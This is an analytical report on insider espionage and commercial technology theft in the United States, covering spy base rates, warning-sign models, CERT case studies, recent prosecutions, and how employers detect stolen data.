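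Benjamin Bishop was a retired lieutenant colonel working as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference, and they began an affair. She asked for help with her research, and he eventually gave her details of nuclear war plans and missile defences. He had to declare his foreign contacts to keep his clearance, so he altered her name on the forms to make it look like a man's. His lawyer said he had acted "for the love of a woman". He was sentenced to more than seven years in prison.

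Journalists called Bishop's affair a honey trap, meaning that the woman had seduced him to get secrets. Prosecutors never charged or named her, so the public record doesn't show whether she was working for China. Bishop would have needed watching either way, but a check for debts, extreme politics or complaints about his job might have found nothing.

### A rate among cleared staff

A security clearance is the US government's permission to see classified information. The number of clearance holders can be used to estimate how common known spies are among them. On 1 October 2012, 4,917,751 people held clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The total reached 5.1 million a year later, then fell to just over four million by late 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

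Of the 67 people in Herbig's study who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time. If an average of 4.5 million people were cleared over those 26 years, the rate is:

37 / (26 × 4.5 million) ≈ 0.32 per million a year

About one in every three million people with clearances begins spying each year and is later identified. The official total of people with clearances includes those who are eligible for access but don't currently have it. In 2019, 2.9 million of 4.2 million had active access, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). Counting only that proportion of the total would raise the rate to about 0.46 per million people a year.

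The rate was probably higher in the 1980s, when 50 people with clearances began spying. With five million clearance holders, that would be one per million a year. Nobody seems to have a reliable count, and the total may have been larger.

All these figures are lower bounds. They leave out cases that the government has kept secret and spies whom nobody has identified, including recent ones who will be exposed later. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, began working for Cuba in 1983. She recruited Montes the following year, and the two travelled to Cuba for training that included practice polygraph tests. The public learned about her only in 2013. A similar spy who started in 2005 could easily be missing from a study that ends in 2015.

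The same delay weakens one of Herbig's more encouraging findings, that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest. Some of the most successful recent spies may not have been caught yet.

The rate is a minimum, and it includes people who tried to spy as well as those who succeeded. More than a quarter of the 67 were caught before they passed anything on. Some had offered their secrets to FBI agents posing as foreign officials.

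It also excludes spies without a clearance, who made up 18% of the earliest group and 43% of the latest. Herbig counts 62 of them across all three periods:

- 22 worked with an accomplice who had, or used to have, access to secrets.
- 21 passed on material that was not classified, though in five cases the law restricted its export.
- 12 had lost their access but remembered secrets or had kept documents.
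- Five stole classified material.
- Two only pretended to have access.

One of the thieves, Randy Jeffries, was a messenger for a company that transcribed secret congressional testimony. In 1985 his job included tearing up classified pages, which he was not cleared to read, and putting them in a dumpster in an alley. He took some home, offered them to the Soviets and asked for $5,000. An employer that vets only the staff who officially handle its secrets can miss people like Jeffries.

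PERSEREC has since moved away from using classification to decide which cases to study. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers the unauthorised removal of any Defense Department property, classified or not.

### The critical-path model

Money problems, foreign ties and resentment are common, so a list of motives is little help in deciding which employee to worry about. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, try to describe how one person gets from an ordinary difficulty to a crime. Their 2015 model has four elements, which tend to occur roughly in this order:

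1. Predispositions: a psychiatric or alcohol problem, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests.
2. Stressors: a bereavement, a debt, a bad performance review or another event that demands adjustment.
3. Concerning behaviour: arguments with colleagues, security violations, unreported travel and similar warning signs.
4. A poor response by the organisation: managers ignore the signs, investigate badly or dismiss the person in a way that makes things worse.

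Shaw and Sellers think that risk grows as these four steps accumulate. Very few employees experience all four, and a sensible manager can still keep someone from going further. The case of Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian convicted of espionage, illustrates the second step, stress. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors found that his wife had cancer. He did most of his spying during the three years before his wife died.

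Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol and seven had convictions for drink-driving. In an unpublished analysis of espionage cases, 78% of insiders had had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had had one before they gave it secrets.

The evidence for the last two steps draws heavily on studies of other crimes. Shaw and Sellers report that 80% of offenders in studies of computer attacks had already come to their employer's attention for lateness, arguments or security violations. They also report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of computer sabotage incidents. Saboteurs tend to have grievances, so these figures may exaggerate how visible a spy would be.

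A more basic weakness is that these figures, like CERT's on dissatisfaction, include no comparison with honest staff. Many people who never spy also go through bad experiences at work such as a poor review, a stressful office or trouble with colleagues. Even the rise from 78% to 92% may mean little, because people hand over secrets after they make contact, so there has been more time for something to go wrong.

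The drinking figures are more striking. Seven of the 24 spies had drink-driving convictions, which must be a higher rate than in most workforces. But nine of the 24 drank more while they were spying, so the drinking was partly a result of the crime.

Hindsight also makes warning signs easier to find. Burkett mentions that Montes won several awards for her analysis and rose to a senior grade. Shaw and Sellers say she alienated colleagues and left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis, and they count her summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a student year in Madrid as possible signs of risk. Both descriptions may be accurate, but before her arrest her managers had more reason to notice the awards.

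Shaw and Sellers write that the science is in its infancy and that its ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". They recommend the model mainly for the more modest task of deciding which employees to investigate first among those who have already caused concern. A checklist could help an investigator ask about a bereavement or a debt that a manager had missed.

The government is well placed to make that comparison because it already keeps files on the people it clears. Researchers could match the 138 spies in Herbig's study who held clearances with colleagues who had not spied. People who don't know which of them had spied could then count the warning signs in each file.

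Practitioners have instead expanded the model mainly by using it. Shaw, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, reports that more than 2,000 of them have trained in it and that their suggestions have led to new categories. He cites some controlled research linking personality disorders to insider risk, and describes software that looks for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimhood in employees' messages. He calls the recent additions, including mergers, redundancies and "community stressors" such as the Covid-19 pandemic, useful hypotheses. A pandemic may well make employees more likely to break rules, but because it affects the whole workforce at once, it gives a security officer little help in choosing whom to investigate.

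## Theft of commercial technology for foreign companies and governments

The CERT study by Collins and colleagues examined 29 thefts from organisations in the United States for the benefit of a foreign government, an existing foreign company or a new company that the insider set up abroad. It is the closest equivalent for commercial technology to PERSEREC's espionage files. The team drew the cases from a database of more than 700 insider incidents of all kinds. They left out classified and export-controlled information, so the study overlaps little with the defence cases.

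### The 29 cases

More than 70% of the insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of insiders who stole for a beneficiary inside the United States. Ten of the 29 cases involved someone with "senior" or "manager" in their job title, and in 25 the insider worked full time.

In 26 cases the insider planned the theft beforehand, and in 27 the insider tried to conceal it, for example by deleting files, logging in as a colleague or lying in an exit interview. Among CERT's earlier 48 cases, only 15 insiders used explicit deception. Deleting a file is concealment but not necessarily deception, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 27 may also be high because cases involving concealment are more likely to reach court. A false name or a wiped laptop helps a prosecutor prove intent, while an engineer who copied files openly can say she thought it was allowed.

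These insiders often took more than their own work. In 18 cases they stole material from both inside and outside their jobs, and in only five did they keep to their own area. Hacking played no known part. The researchers knew what computer access the insider had in 21 cases:

- In 11, the insider had permission to open the stolen material.
- In six, the insider had an account but no permission to see that material.
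- In four, the insider had no authorised computer access, and bribed colleagues, stole their passwords or tricked people into helping.

### Why foreign thefts appear to cost more

Thefts for foreign beneficiaries cost the victim about four times as much, on average, as thefts for domestic ones, according to Collins and colleagues. Some difference is unsurprising, because a US court can order an American company to stop using a stolen design but has much less power over a factory abroad. The insider may also be beyond the court's reach. One of the engineers in the study fled while on bail and was still at large when the study was written.

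But an average over so few cases depends heavily on the largest ones. The estimated damage exceeded $100 million in two of the 29 cases, and those two alone would add almost $7 million to the average. Some of the values are also doubtful measures of loss. One insider took a formula that had cost more than half a billion dollars to develop, but the owner still had the formula afterwards.

The result of this comparison may depend more on what insiders took than on where it went. Scientists and engineers tend to take designs and formulas, while salespeople, who are more common in domestic cases, tend to take customer lists. A fairer test would compare the theft of a formula for a competitor in Ohio with the theft of a similar one for a competitor overseas.

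### Who made the first approach

Collins and colleagues also tried to establish who started each theft. In six cases, a foreign organisation contacted the insider and provided money or technical means. In 11, the insider approached the foreign organisation and had no apparent help with the theft. In the other 12, the two were in touch, but it is unclear who started it.

Foreign organisations started between six (21%) and 18 (62%) of the 29 thefts, depending on how many of the 12 unclear cases they started. The study groups all 12 with the six clear ones as "externally influenced", which gives the impression that the higher figure is correct. If the unclear cases divided in the same way as the 17 clear cases, foreign organisations started about ten of the 29, or 35%. Seventeen cases is a small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 62%. Still, the 35% estimate is not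 far from the share of American spies whom foreign intelligence services recruited, which was just over a quarter.

Sorting the cases also involved some judgment. Two engineers stole from four companies and set up a business with money from a foreign government, but the study classifies their theft as self-started, presumably because they had the idea first.

Training staff to report approaches from abroad could therefore have prevented at most 18 of these thefts, and perhaps only six. Some approaches are also hard to recognise, because many honest engineers lecture abroad and do some consulting. One senior research engineer accepted an invitation to lecture in his country of birth. During the trip, a company offered him work as a consultant, and over more than five years it paid him more than $150,000 for his employer's secrets, which had an estimated value of more than $45 million.

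The study's figures for the two CERT profiles add little to this. Its chart shows 19 ambitious leaders and 10 entitled independents, while the text implies 20 and nine. Either way, the profiles closely match the type of first contact, because all 18 externally influenced insiders count as ambitious leaders and nine of the other 11 as entitled independents. CERT's 2011 model had put every theft for a foreign beneficiary in the ambitious-leader group, so the profiles partly reflect how the researchers chose to classify cases.

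### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

Saudi bribery of Twitter staff shows in unusual detail how a foreign government can recruit a company's employee, although the Saudis wanted users' personal data, not technology. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) includes the appeals court's account of what followed.

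In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for some Saudi entrepreneurs, and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Binasaker first asked for help getting the prince's account verified, an ordinary request for someone in Abouammo's job. In London that December, he gave Abouammo a watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, and Binasaker later emailed Abouammo a dossier on it.

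Over the following weeks Abouammo repeatedly looked up the account in an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses and phone numbers. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo left Twitter that May, and two more payments of $100,000 followed. Like the furniture importer who recruited Gregg Bergersen at the Pentagon, Binasaker began with a friendly professional relationship and a gift, and the large payments came later.

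Abouammo told the FBI he felt bad about introducing Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah. Alzabarah met Binasaker in May 2015 and then repeatedly opened the same anonymous account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, he left the country the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and resigned by email on the way. He then took a job with the prince's personal foundation. Prosecutors charged him in 2019, along with an alleged go-between, and believed both were in Saudi Arabia. Alzabarah has not stood trial, so the claims against him remain allegations.

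There was strong evidence that Abouammo was paid, but weaker evidence of what he gave in return. Investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker. The trial judge found considerable circumstantial evidence, but no direct evidence, that he had passed on the information he looked up. In 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him on five others. None of the charges was theft of trade secrets, so tallies of Economic Espionage Act cases omit his.

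He received a 42-month sentence, but in December 2024 the appeals court ordered a new sentencing hearing because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). He left prison in June 2025, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

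In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), decided in June, the US Supreme Court overturned one of Abouammo's six convictions and sent the case back to the appeals court. That conviction was for faking an invoice at his home in Seattle while FBI agents waited downstairs. The court held that the trial on that count should have taken place in Seattle, not San Francisco. The ruling did not affect the other five convictions.

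### Three engineers accused of taking chip secrets

In February 2026, a grand jury charged Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction. The three are engineers from Iran who lived together in San Jose. Unlike the Twitter case, theirs concerns technology, and prosecutors in California have not publicly identified a recruiter, a payment or a foreign buyer.

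The allegations come from the *Indictment* (2026) filed by the US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Samaneh worked on the security of the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Between August 2021 and July 2023 she allegedly sent more than 300 Google files to a foreign-based messaging app, in channels named after herself, her sister and her husband. Soroor allegedly sent more than 35 during a three-month internship at Google. Some of the files later turned up on Soroor's work laptop at another chip company, and investigators found traces of others on Khosravi's work laptop at a third, which made Snapdragon processors, a Qualcomm brand.

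Google's monitoring detected Samaneh's uploads in July 2023. In August she signed a statement saying she had shared nothing, and the same day someone used a laptop linked to the couple to search for how to delete messages. Prosecutors say she then began photographing Khosravi's work screens. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, about 24 of these photographs were taken with her phone. While they were there, at least 19 photographs of his screens were opened on her laptop, and Khosravi opened more of his employer's files.

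The US Attorney's Office's press release *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes this as transferring data to Iran, but the indictment does not allege that anyone in Iran received it. Someone who opens a stolen file on her own laptop in Tehran has in one sense moved it to Iran, but she may not have given it to anyone. The charge of trade-secret theft does not require a foreign recipient, and the example prosecutors give is that the defendants opened secrets while working for a competitor or potential competitor. It's not clear that these allegations would have met CERT's condition of a foreign beneficiary.

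If prosecutors prove that the defendants deleted files and made false statements, that will be good evidence that they knew they were doing wrong, but it won't establish whom they did it for. In March 2026 Khosravi pleaded not guilty and a judge approved bond for all three defendants, who are presumed innocent, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*.

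### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

In most cases the insider stands trial and the recruiter stays abroad. An exception is Xu Yanjun, an official in the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service. He was arrested in Belgium in 2018 and became the first Chinese spy extradited to the United States. In 2021 a jury convicted him of trying to steal designs for an engine fan from GE Aviation in Ohio, according to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024). According to court documents cited by Fox News, he targeted American aviation companies and recruited their employees.

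Xu's four convictions were all for attempt or conspiracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. The verdict proves that he sought GE's design, but not that GE lost it. Nor can we infer from it how often such approaches work. If an engineer reports a recruiter, the FBI has a chance to build a case. If she quietly refuses, nobody may hear about it, and if she accepts, the case becomes public only if someone catches her.

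Xu received a 20-year sentence in November 2022 and served less than seven years, counting from his arrest. President Biden released him in November 2024 in exchange for three Americans held in China. The warrant, the US Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024), gives the national interest as the reason. Insiders who live in the United States face a much greater personal risk than someone like Xu, because they can't usually expect a government to bargain for their release.

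### Loyalty, pay and career gain

An insider may help a foreign organisation for money, for a better job or business, or to help a country. The table shows what the public record contains about each motive for several of the insiders. The first three are from the CERT study, which does not name them.

| Insider | Pay | Career or business | Tie to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer who gave a lecture abroad | More than $150,000 | Secret consulting work | Born there |
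| Research associate at a manufacturer | Cash, over more than 15 trips | None recorded | Born there |
| Engineer at a car maker | None recorded | Two jobs in the foreign country | Not stated |
| Abouammo | A watch and $300,000 | Consultancy with Saudi contacts | None recorded |
| Alzabarah (accused) | Alleged, amount not given | Job at the prince's foundation | Saudi citizen |
| The three San Jose engineers (accused) | None alleged | Files on work laptops at other chip companies | From Iran |

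Pay is the easiest of the three motives to prove, because it leaves bank records and witnesses. Career gain is also fairly visible. The engineer at the car maker, for example, used stolen specifications in his job search, then copied thousands more documents the night before he left for a job abroad. Loyalty usually leaves no evidence unless the insider talks about it. Court records will therefore make pay look more important relative to loyalty than it was.

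The main motive may be unclear even when all the facts are known. The research associate was unhappy at work, took cash and helped a company in his country of birth. He might have refused without the money, or he might have done it for less because he was angry. Alzabarah's new job could have been a reward he wanted from the start, or just the work he could get soon after fleeing.

Courts seldom have to decide why someone stole technology, because a charge of economic espionage depends on what the thief knew or intended. An engineer who sells a design to a foreign ministry purely for cash can be as guilty as one who gives it away out of patriotism. It can still be hard to prove that the thief knew a foreign government would benefit. In August 2026 a judge overturned the economic-espionage convictions of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding for lack of such proof but let his trade-secret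 convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

### What the country-of-birth figures describe

The chart in CERT's study shows that the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth in 22 of the 29 cases. The figures in the text add up to 21, with 16 of the 18 externally influenced cases and five of the other 11. Collins and colleagues suggest that a sense of duty to the country of birth may override loyalty to an employer.

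Loyalty may motivate some insiders, but it isn't needed to explain the figures. A foreign company that wants an American competitor's formula will find it easiest to approach someone who speaks its language and has friends or relatives nearby. An engineer who hopes to move home will look for a job there, whatever he thinks of its government. If loyalty were the main reason, the pattern should be at least as strong among insiders who chose the beneficiary themselves, but it was much weaker, at five of 11. Chance would produce a gap this wide only about 3% of the time, though the 12 unclear cases make the comparison less reliable. The pattern seems to depend at least as much on whom foreign organisations approach as on how insiders feel.

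The study's figures also cover only prosecuted thefts for foreign beneficiaries, so they exclude thefts for American competitors, which make up a large share of prosecutions. Investigators may examine staff with foreign ties more closely than other staff.

The figures also don't measure how likely a foreign-born engineer is to steal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 22 cases took place over ten years and that 500,000 foreign-born engineers worked in the United States each year. That would be 22 known thefts in five million staff-years, or about four per million a year. Suppose also that CERT's collection contains only one in 20 such thefts. The rate would then be about 90 per million, and more than 9,999 in every 10,000 of these engineers would steal nothing for their country of birth in a given year.

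## How thefts come to light

Companies usually learn about stolen technology from people, who seldom work in computer security. Among the 48 thefts for business advantage in CERT's collection, non-technical employees discovered 72% of those where Moore and colleagues could tell who had discovered the theft, compared with 11% across CERT's whole collection of insider crimes. Companies often learned of a theft from customers and other informants, from co-workers who reported something suspicious, or from the sudden appearance of a new competitor.

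The 72% figure doesn't mean that monitoring software is useless. Some of these employers may have had very little of it. Thefts that companies notice late are also more likely to reach court. If software detects an engineer copying files on her last day, the company can recover the files and settle quietly. If the company learns of the theft only when a rival product appears, it has already lost money and has more reason to sue or call the FBI.

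People also discover most insider fraud. A study reported in Infosecurity Magazine found that detection software was known to have helped uncover only 6% of fraud cases, and that audits and staff whistle-blowing were the most common means of discovery. Auditors can find missing money, but they are less likely to notice that someone has copied a design, because the original is still there.

### Signs of preparation

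Colleagues have more to notice when a theft takes planning. In ambitious-leader cases, someone recruits or steers insiders for a larger plan. Moore and colleagues found behavioural or technical warning signs before the crime in all 21 of their cases of this type. One insider spent several years travelling abroad and logging in remotely while claiming to be on sick leave. Another, described by Hanley and colleagues, was about to join a competitor when he persuaded a co-worker to copy his files to an external drive, supposedly to free up disk space.

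The researchers found warning signs in all 21 cases, but they already knew that each case had ended in theft. They might have found something odd in the files of many honest employees too. An engineer who decides in his last week to copy his own project may give no warning.

Chatbots can now record some of this planning. In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleged in a New York court that a former senior engineer had used a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to Rumor, a rival start-up. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia says he ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him.

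This is only Dorsia's account. If the chats are as it describes, they are good evidence that the engineer knew he shouldn't take the material, which is often hard to prove, but weaker evidence that he took it. Many people ask for advice about joining a competitor, and Dorsia would still have to show what left the company.

### Why simple access alarms miss most copying

The simplest alarm goes off when someone tries to open a file without permission, but almost three-quarters of the insiders in the 48 cases had permission to see what they stole, compared with 31% of insiders across all the insider crimes CERT studied. An engineer who opens the drawings for her own component to steal them leaves the same access record as when she opens them for work.

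Stricter permissions would make theft harder for the remaining quarter, but a company can't lock engineers out of their own designs. An alarm for activity at odd hours would do little better, because 78% of the thefts whose time CERT knew took place during working hours.

The amount copied is more informative. In many of the thefts shortly before resignation, the insider downloaded much more than usual, according to Moore and colleagues. To use that clue, a company needs to know how much each person normally downloads, and its system will sometimes flag honest employees having an unusual week.

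### How the data leaves

Hanley and colleagues examined how insiders removed data in 50 thefts of intellectual property. The shares for the different routes add up to more than 100% because some insiders used several.

| Route | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work email | 15 | 30% |
| Removable media, such as CDs and USB drives | 15 | 30% |
| Remote access to the company's network | 14 | 28% |
| Laptop | 10 | 20% |
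| Paper or other physical removal | 4 | 8% |
| Other file transfers from inside the network | 3 | 6% |

Seven of the 15 insiders who used email also used another route, most often a laptop. An investigator who finds a suspicious email should therefore check other routes before deciding how much was taken.

The team chose these 50 cases from a pool of 64 because the thefts would probably have left traces on a computer or network. The 8% for physical removal therefore underestimates its share of all thefts. The table also has no data on people who relied on memory.

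The figures are old as well. Insiders who used removable media mostly chose CDs before 2005 and USB or external drives afterwards, so the mix can change within a few years. There seems to be no comparable breakdown for 2025 or 2026 that includes cloud storage and AI tools. Individual cases show that insiders now use cloud accounts too. Justia's *United States v. You* (2023) describes a Coca-Cola chemist who moved secret formulas to her Google Drive account, and from there to a USB drive, on her last night at the company. She then joined Eastman and copied its files to the same account and drive.

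### Reviewing departing staff

When someone resigns, the employer has a reason to check that person's records and a limited period of activity to search. CERT recommends concentrating on the month before and the month after someone leaves. Of the 48 insiders, 56% stole something within a month of leaving, compared with 9% of insiders across all the crimes CERT studied.

The employer has to start collecting records before anyone resigns. Collins and colleagues advise companies to keep at least a month of logs for every employee, covering access to critical files and to buildings. When someone resigns, a designated person goes through that employee's logs. Hanley and colleagues suggest looking for large file transfers, suspicious email, access after hours and use of removable media. *Insider Threat Control* (Hanley and Montelibano, 2011) proposes central logging, which spares the reviewer from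 searching each system separately.

The leaver also returns laptops and documents, signs the confidentiality agreement again and loses access to the company's systems. Companies sometimes forget to remove access. Hanley and colleagues describe two contract programmers who still had remote access after their contracts ended and used it to download source code they claimed to own. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports Apple's claim that a bug let a former engineer keep access for weeks after leaving.

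A departing employee's signed statement that they have kept nothing is poor evidence that nothing is missing. The Coca-Cola chemist certified that she had kept no confidential information. According to the National Law Review, so did a General Motors engineer who had copied thousands of files. If the theft is discovered later, though, the false statement helps to show that the person knew they were doing wrong.

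Examining a departing employee's equipment can reveal a theft. In one case that Collins and colleagues describe, a co-worker noticed during a business trip that a product development director was unusually interested in a foreign competitor. The director resigned abruptly a few weeks later. The company examined his laptop, saw that he had deleted all the temporary files, and then found a hidden file containing 44 gigabytes of unauthorised data. Officers found a USB drive with the company's formulas in his luggage as he tried to leave the country.

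Ordinary office records can also raise suspicion. PCC Airfoils, an Ohio maker of gas turbine parts, sued a former engineer because of a printer log, according to HCAMag's *Sixth Circuit lowers bar for employers chasing engineers over trade secrets* (2026). An appeals court ruled for the company on a procedural point in May 2026, but the ruling does not establish that he took anything.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many thefts these reviews find. In CERT's data, 56% of insiders are known to have stolen something in their last month, so a review that covered only that month could have caught roughly 56% of them at most.

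The true ceiling could be lower. If employers mainly search the last month, they will mainly find thefts from that month, and CERT's files will mostly contain those thefts. The surveys of departing staff suggest that many employers don't search at all.

Logs kept for only a short time can miss earlier thefts. Collins and colleagues describe an engineer at a car maker who first downloaded design specifications nearly two years before leaving, copied thousands more documents the night before departure, and sent a resignation letter only after two weeks in the new job abroad. When the letter arrived, the documents were already in another country, and a month of logs would have included the second theft but not the first.

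### When someone uses the material

Some thefts come to light when someone uses the stolen technology. One man took a backup tape on his last day, then demonstrated a slightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show. His old colleagues saw it and alerted the authorities. In another case, a foreign competitor's technology improved suspiciously fast, and an employee of the victim company reported a suspected insider.

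People at the receiving organisation may also know where the material came from. Collins and colleagues describe a theft by the senior research engineer whom a foreign company had recruited on a lecture trip. The company paid him for more than five years, sending the money to his relatives to hide it. His employer found out when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the foreign company. A court sentenced the engineer to probation and home detention, and the foreign company had to pay a fine of more than $4 million.

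Discoveries like this depend heavily on luck. Waymo learned about Uber's circuit board from a supplier's misdirected email. The General Motors files turned up at a company uninvolved in the theft, which employed the engineer's husband. After the company confronted him about a competing business he was running on the side, its staff found a bag containing some of the company's own components and a hard drive full of General Motors documents.

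After a company finds one theft, it may look for others. Apple, for example, later alleged that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. A rise in known thefts at one company can therefore result from a single investigation.

Companies are most likely to discover a theft through the use of the stolen technology when the public can see the resulting product. A competitor can use a stolen manufacturing method inside its own factory for years without being noticed. It can also save months by learning which experiments failed, and nothing in the finished product will reveal that. People who take files just in case, as more than a third of CERT's entitled independents did, may never use them, so their former employers are unlikely to learn of the theft unless they check.

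### How spies are exposed

A spy usually has to deal with a foreign intelligence service, which may have traitors of its own. *Treason 101*, an official US security briefing, estimates that a defector or a source inside the foreign service exposed about half of the arrested spies who had clearances. The briefing is meant to discourage spying and gives no source for the estimate, so the figure is best treated as approximate. The danger is still real, because even a careful spy cannot stop an officer abroad from changing sides.

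The job applicant played much the same role as a defector, but the research engineer's employer found this source by chance in a job interview, whereas governments recruit sources inside foreign services.

Spies who volunteer also risk being caught because the FBI watches the places where they are likely to offer their services. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, collected public information on 139 Americans charged with spying. From 1976 onwards, at least 16 of them telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. FBI agents met all 16, bought what they had and arrested them. Thomas Cavanagh, a radar engineer at the defence company Northrop, was short of money and offered documents for $25,000 to an undercover FBI agent he believed was from the KGB. He received a life sentence.

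Other would-be spies made stranger mistakes. One threw a package of classified material over the embassy wall with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which took it away. Another man unknowingly told an off-duty policeman in a bar that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

Taylor and Snow found that 23% of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% of those detected from 1978 onwards. They attribute much of the increase to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a special court to approve wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents. The court approved an average of 530 wiretaps a year between 1980 and 1994. Before the Act, the attorney general approved about 177 a year without a warrant, and judges sometimes rejected the resulting evidence.

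The Act probably helped, but Taylor and Snow accept that its contribution is hard to document. The 1980s also produced many young servicemen who were bad at spying. In Herbig's PERSEREC study, 39% of the spies who began in the 1980s were intercepted before they passed anything on, compared with 28% of those who began later. The court was still approving an average of about 550 wiretaps a year from 1990 to 1994, so the volunteers' lack of skill may explain much of the earlier rise.

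Relatives and accomplices also expose some spies. The former wife of John Walker, the Navy radioman, reported him to the FBI. In other cases, investigators find the evidence in the recipient's possession. A search of a jihadist website operator's London home turned up a disk containing a US Navy battle group's classified travel plan. The disk and a tip from a former roommate led investigators to Hassan Abujihaad, who had served on one of the ships.

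An engineer who takes designs to an ordinary competitor avoids most of the methods that expose spies, because employers can't tap the competitor's telephones or send undercover agents to pose as its recruiters. Engineers who offer designs to a foreign government still face those methods, since the FBI may already be watching the buyer.

### How long discovery takes

The best figures on time are for spies. Herbig recorded how long each person's spying lasted:

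| Duration | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |

About half of the spies who began after 1989 were intercepted or lasted less than a year. *Treason 101* gives a similar figure, 47%, for spies caught within their first year. Spies who handed something over lasted much longer. Of the 155 who did so across all three periods, about a quarter lasted less than a year, 39% between one and five years, and 36% five years or more.

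These figures measure how long people spied, but a spy can be caught long after stopping. Robert Lipka, who had worked at the National Security Agency, was arrested in 1996, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

Even a deliberate search for a spy can take years. Aldrich Ames began selling CIA secrets in 1985, and the FBI was looking for a spy inside the agency by 1987. It dropped the search in 1989, resumed it in 1991, identified Ames in March 1993 and arrested him in February 1994. During that time he paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning about $62,000 a year.

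CERT gives no average time to discovery for technology theft. Fewer than a third of the 48 insiders kept stealing for more than a month, but that describes how long they spent taking material. Their employers may have found out much later. Individual cases vary widely:

| Case | Time from first known theft | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer paid by a foreign company | More than five years | A job applicant |
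| Engineer at a car maker | About three years, to arrest | Not stated |
| Samaneh Ghandali at Google (accused) | Almost two years | Google's monitoring |
| Anthony Levandowski at Google | About a year | A supplier's email |
| Engineer at General Motors | At least a few months | Staff at her husband's employer |

Five cases are too few to establish a typical time, especially since long and unusual thefts attract more attention. In a Ponemon Institute survey, companies took an average of nearly 90 days to recognise insider fraud and then usually about three months to find the cause, according to CRN's *Rogue Employees Are Good At Covering Their Tracks*. Technology theft may well take longer to notice, because no money goes missing.

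All these times come from thefts and frauds that somebody eventually noticed, so they are too short as estimates for all thefts and frauds. The problem is worst for recent years, because only the thefts and frauds that were discovered quickly have been counted so far. A company that finds nothing wrong with this year's leavers could still learn of a theft five years from now. It could probably still sue, because the time limit for a federal civil claim normally runs from discovery, but by then the logs from the employee's last month may no longer exist.

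## Why screening staff for thieves yields mostly false alarms

Most of the discoveries described so far began with a specific lead, such as a resignation, a tip from a colleague or a suspicious product. An employer that screens its staff has no suspect, so it gives everyone the same test and investigates whoever fails. Because nearly all staff are honest, a test can be right about almost everyone and still flag far more innocent people than thieves.

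### The arithmetic of a rare crime

The chance that a flagged person is guilty depends on the base rate, p, on the share of thieves the test flags, s, and on the share of innocent people it flags, f. Flagged thieves make up sp of the staff and flagged innocent people make up f(1 − p), so the chance that a flagged person is a thief is:

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that one in 1,000 staff steals technology in a year, which is close to the middle estimate for thefts worth suing over. Suppose also that a screening test flags 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent people. A company with 10,000 staff has ten thieves, and the test flags nine of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent staff, so only about 8% of the people it flags are thieves. For most flagged people to be thieves, the test would have to flag fewer than about one in 1,100 innocent people (0.09%).

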